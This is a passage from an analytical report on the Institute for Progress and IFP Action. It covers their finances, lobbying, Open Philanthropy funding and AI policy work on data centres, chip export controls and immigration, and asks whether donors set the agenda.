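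IFP Action had not paid the bill by the end of 2024. It owed IFP $92,376, and had recorded no such debt a year earlier. The $46,130 bill accounts for half of this. The other half matches, to within a dollar, a $46,245 deduction that IFP Action made from its net assets for earlier periods. IFP Action therefore probably also owed IFP for shared costs from before 2024 and did not record the debt at the time. Until IFP Action pays, IFP is covering costs for an organisation that exists partly to lobby. IFP Action had about $1.3 million in cash and money market funds, so it could easily afford to pay.

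"Government relations" usually means hired lobbyists, but IFP Action did not name the firms it paid or the issues they worked on. Lobbying registrations under a separate law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, give some indication. The Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Regulations on Non-Profit Organizations* explains that nonprofits above certain spending thresholds must register employees they pay to lobby federal officials. Outside lobbying firms file a registration for each client.

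ProPublica's *Lobbying by IFP Action* lists one registration whose stated aim is to increase visa opportunities for workers in science and technology. Another firm registered in September 2023 to work for IFP Action on energy and permitting. Ridge Path Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2026) covers high-skilled labour and visas and was filed for a consultancy acting on IFP Action's behalf.

None of the three registrations mentions AI, although the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave IFP Action $341,660 for "AI policy". Lobbyists can add issues in their quarterly reports, so the omission does not rule out lobbying on AI. IFP Action still had most of its money at the end of 2024, so it may not have spent that grant yet.

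## Funding and AI policy work, 2024 to 2026

IFP's latest available return is for 2024, so its revenue, spending, pay and receivables for 2025 are still unknown. In October 2026, Lucidodata still listed 2024 as IFP's most recent year. The 2025 return was due in mid-November 2026 if IFP took its usual extension, and it would not become public immediately.

IFP has already counted the last $2.6 million instalment of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant as revenue, so its 2025 revenue will not include it. If IFP's other income and its spending stayed at 2024 levels, its net assets fell to about $1.1 million by the end of 2025, less than four months of spending. But in January 2026 IFP was hiring and offering outside authors $10,000 each for project plans, so it had probably secured a large new commitment by then. If a donor made that commitment in 2025, IFP's reported revenue for the year will jump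 again.

### Grants after March 2023

One possible source of IFP's funding is a fund that Open Philanthropy launched in March 2025. *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (Berger and Reid, 2025) promised at least $120 million over three years to speed up economic growth and scientific progress and lower the cost of living. Good Ventures committed $60 million and other private donors matched it. Patrick Collison, one of IFP's early supporters, also contributed.

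The fund took over Open Philanthropy's innovation policy work, which had included both of its awards to IFP. Berger and Reid called Open Philanthropy a founding donor of IFP but announced no new grant to IFP. They put Open Philanthropy's grants for scientific and technological progress since 2021 at over $20 million. If the total was close to $20 million, the two awards to IFP and IFP Action made up more than half of it. IFP was therefore probably Open Philanthropy's main grantee in this field, and Open Philanthropy had its own reasons to want IFP to do well.

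In November 2025 Giving Green, which researches climate charities for donors, said its fund would award IFP a grant for work on permitting reform and electricity transmission, but did not give the amount. The grant is for a specific project, unlike Open Philanthropy's general support, and AI is not part of its purpose.

Impala reports that IFP's largest grant in 2024 was over $500,000 but does not name the donor. IFP's public support figures are inconsistent with a new gift of that size from a private foundation, so the money probably came through a public charity, such as Fidelity's charitable gift fund. It could also be the second instalment of Open Philanthropy's grant.

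### Data centres in exchange for security

In June 2024, fifteen months after Open Philanthropy's general support grant, IFP launched *Compute in America*, a three-part series on the data centres that train and run AI models. IFP wanted companies to build them in the United States, power them with new energy technologies and protect the models from theft. Brian Potter wrote the first part, on how to build a data centre, and Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two.

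Fist and Datta set out their full plan in the final part of the Institute for Progress series, published in early 2025. They wrote that a data centre built with Nvidia's H100 chips costs about $11,250 per chip per year, spread over four years, and that electricity costs only about 5 percent of that. Owners therefore want to run the chips around the clock, which takes a constant supply of power. Fist and Datta expected a single training cluster to need up to 5 gigawatts, about fifty times as much as the largest clusters at the time. But a new transmission line takes an average of ten years to build, so they feared that companies would go to the Gulf states instead.

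Fist and Datta proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models from foreign governments' hackers. They saw a market failure in AI security, since a company that spends heavily on it risks falling behind its rivals. Faster access to power would make that spending worthwhile.

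In January 2025, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI data centres that took many of the basic steps. Fist and Datta thought it did too little about permits and security. They also objected to its requirement that the data centres use only clean energy, because they wanted natural gas to supply much of the power in the near term. IFP's series began before the order, but IFP did not claim credit for the order in its plan, and the overlap is not enough to establish influence. IFP also published the proposal, as *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, in a 2025 policy playbook that it produced with conservative groups.

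### Chip export controls

IFP wanted the United States to build more computing power and sell less of it to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed the H20, a weaker chip that it could legally sell there. IFP argued in a 2025 paper that the export rules overlooked the H20's strength at inference, the work of running a trained model. It said the H20 was 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at inference, which had also become important for improving models. IFP urged the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, to block H20 shipments immediately, extend the rules to inference chips, and track chips sent to high-risk places.

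The government banned the H20 in April 2025, according to an analysis of Nvidia's Chinese business by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank. The next dispute was over the B30A, a chip for China from Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell generation. In an October paper for IFP, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) assessed the effects of exporting it. In early November, President Trump said that only the United States would have the most advanced chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025) does not credit any particular group with this decision. Both decisions went the way IFP wanted, but that does not prove IFP caused them.

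In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, an older chip than the B30A but almost six times as powerful as the H20. IFP opposed such sales in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200, still supplied over 70 percent of the computing power in xAI's Colossus data centre in June 2025. IFP estimated that Chinese companies could use them to build supercomputers that performed about as well as the best American ones, though training would cost roughly 50 percent more. It also estimated that Chinese factories would make few chips of this quality, equal to 1 to 2 percent of US production in 2026.

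Brookings set out the case for selling the chips in an article on the decision. The commercial argument was that strict controls denied American companies access to a huge market. The article also relied on the claim that AI progress had plateaued, so there was little danger of China reaching superintelligence first. Models kept improving quickly in 2026, which weakens the plateau claim but not the commercial argument.

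The decision went against IFP, but other organisations kept using its numbers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited its estimate that China would buy more than two million chips in a year without restrictions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funds, used IFP's production estimates in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. The institute calculated that the new policy allowed sales of about 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, roughly two years of Chinese production. IFP's January newsletter, *IFP Update* (2026), also reported citations in the *Financial Times* and *Foreign Affairs*. These citations are good evidence that people in the debate took IFP's analysis seriously, though they show little about its effect on policy.

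### Immigration and AI talent

IFP has worked on immigration since its founding. Immigration matters for AI because American companies and universities recruit many of their researchers abroad, as IFP argued in its March 2025 submission on the government's AI Action Plan.

Some of IFP's later immigration work is less closely connected to AI. In January 2026 it published an analysis by Jeremy Neufeld and Violet Buxton-Walsh on Optional Practical Training, a program that lets international students work in the United States. Many employers don't have to pay Social Security and Medicare taxes on workers they hire through the program. The analysis estimated that ending this exemption would raise $27 billion to $36 billion over ten years. Ending the exemption would also make international graduates more expensive to hire, so opponents of the program could use the estimate too. The same month,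 Connor O'Brien of IFP wrote in the *Houston Chronicle* about new Texas rules on the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers.

### Projects to prepare for advanced AI

IFP's broadest AI project is *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals that it began publishing in August 2025. The first sixteen were for projects that IFP thought companies would not build quickly enough on their own. Some would use AI to speed up science, for example by automating laboratories or checking whether published results hold up. Others would reduce AI's dangers by detecting new pathogens, fixing insecure software or protecting AI models from theft by foreign states.

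The clearest policy result came from Watney's proposal for "X-Labs", which would give independent research organisations large, flexible grants instead of funding scientists one project at a time. The Institute for Progress (IFP) said the proposal had inspired a bipartisan bill and a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme called Tech Labs, which will invest up to $1 billion over five years and give each organisation $10 million to $50 million a year. This is IFP's own account, but it is plausible because IFP had been working with the NSF on new ways to fund research since 2023. The result concerns metascience, one of IFP's original subjects, as much as AI.

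IFP reported smaller results from other proposals. Congressional staff were drafting a bill based on a proposal about replicating research, and a new philanthropic fund would buy drug companies' regulatory documents for training AI. IFP also became a small funder of AI projects itself. Herbie Bradley, who had proposed using AI to rewrite insecure open-source code, received grants from IFP and other funders to explore starting a nonprofit.

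Public figures praised the collection. Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, thanked IFP for coordinating proposals to guide a Senate initiative on using AI to accelerate science. Daniel Correa, the head of the Federation of American Scientists, also contributed a statement, but he was less independent of IFP. He was on its board in 2024, and the federation had received a research grant from IFP the year before.

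In January 2026 IFP opened the project to anyone with an idea, promising to help authors develop their plans and introduce them to funders. IFP said that philanthropies and government officials had been asking it where to direct new money, and cited the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. One of the project's advisers is Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

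IFP did not name a funder for the project in its call for proposals. When it launched in 2022, it said it took no money from corporations. Having Zaremba as an adviser is consistent with that, but it gives someone from a leading AI company a role in vetting ideas that the company's own foundation might pay for.

### Did donors choose the agenda?

Open Philanthropy funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but not IFP, through its programme on AI risk. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025) describes the institute as a think tank working on AI policy and standards, the governance of computing power, and international governance.

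| Recipient | Date | Amount | Average per year | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, probably with IFP Action | October 2021 | $2,215,000 | $1.5 million | Innovation policy |
| IFP and IFP Action | March 2023 | $9,341,660 | $3.1 million | Innovation policy |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | April 2025 | $11,510,081 | $5.8 million | Potential risks from advanced AI |

The 2025 award was also for general support, so a funder can still influence the subject of the work when a grant has that label. A donor that gives general support to a think tank working only on AI has effectively chosen AI. IFP, by contrast, could have spent its general support on housing, vaccines or visas, and it spent much of it on subjects other than AI.

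Some evidence suggests a more active role. Open Philanthropy's Action Fund gave IFP Action $341,660 for "AI policy". The October 2021 grant was also for work relevant to the funder's own grantmaking areas, which included AI risk, although the grant description did not name it.

The description of the 2023 award also changed. Good Ventures had listed biosecurity among IFP's subjects, while Open Philanthropy's later version lists "biotechnology, and other emerging technologies", which is broad enough to include AI. The later version also covers the grants to IFP Action, so Open Philanthropy may have changed the wording when it added the money for AI policy. Because the main grant was already in place, the new wording is better evidence that the funder knew about IFP's wider interests than that it had asked for them.

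Alternatively, donors may have backed people who already wanted to do this work. Watney's career partly supports this. At the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he led work on emerging technologies, including AI, according to Cato Unbound. At the Progressive Policy Institute, he worked on high-skill immigration, science funding and AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Caleb Watney*. He was therefore interested in most of IFP's subjects before Open Philanthropy funded it.

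But that doesn't explain IFP's position on chips. The United States introduced its first export controls on AI chips in 2022, after Watney left both jobs, and people other than Watney wrote IFP's main reports on the subject. Fist, who led IFP's technology work, was not yet among its best-paid staff in 2023.

The timing best fits a third explanation, that unrestricted money let IFP expand into AI as the subject became more important. The founders left AI out of their first three areas in 2022. Open Philanthropy then promised three years of general support, and IFP built up its AI work during that period. When Berger and Reid praised IFP in March 2025, they cited its partnership with the NSF and did not mention AI.

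Freedom to expand does not explain IFP's choice of positions. Its support for chip controls is close to that of Open Philanthropy's AI grantees, which could reflect Open Philanthropy's influence or hiring from the same small field of experts. The position also had plenty of support elsewhere. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the H200 decision "nuts", and IFP would not have needed a donor's encouragement to oppose it.

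### Where IFP disagrees with its funders' other allies

IFP is more sceptical of some AI regulation than many people who work on AI safety. In *The Launch Sequence*, it agreed with the criticism that their proposals often rely on "brittle, top-down control". It gave the example of requiring developers to get a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. IFP also thought safety researchers put too much effort into stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading and too little into defences for a world where everyone has them.

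This view is in some tension with IFP's support for chip controls, which are meant to limit who gets powerful AI. The two are compatible if the controls only need to allow time to develop better defences. Still, a think tank that took its positions from the AI safety movement would be unlikely to criticise one of the movement's best-known proposals this openly.

IFP evidently did not have to agree with Giving Green on everything to get its grant. Giving Green wants to reduce emissions from the electricity grid, yet it chose to fund IFP months after IFP had called for more natural gas to power data centres.

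### From grantee to grantmaker

In July 2026 Watney left IFP to become the first managing director of public policy at Coefficient Giving, IFP's largest funder. In *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), the funder credited IFP with "an incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", meaning results that would not have happened without IFP. The funder gave no examples, and it was praising both an organisation it had funded and the person it had just hired.

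Watney now oversees US AI policy, government relations and the Abundance and Growth Fund. The fund's programme director, Matt Clancy, previously worked with Watney at IFP. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving reported that Jordan Dworkin, one of its associate programme officers in the same area, had written for IFP about government funding for replication studies.

Luke Muehlhauser, who previously ran the funder's US AI policy grants, helped recruit Watney to take them over. This suggests that ideas have moved in both directions between IFP and its funder. Watney said he wanted to apply what he had learned at IFP to other policy organisations.

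Watney's appointment also changes what can be inferred from future grants. Until 2026 different people ran the AI policy and innovation policy programmes, so which programme made a grant was useful evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted from IFP. The same person now oversees both, so a grant from the Abundance and Growth Fund would no longer show that the funder's AI policy staff had stayed out of the decision, even though Coefficient Giving does not list AI among the fund's main areas. Coefficient Giving's announcement did not say whether he would take part in decisions about grants to IFP.
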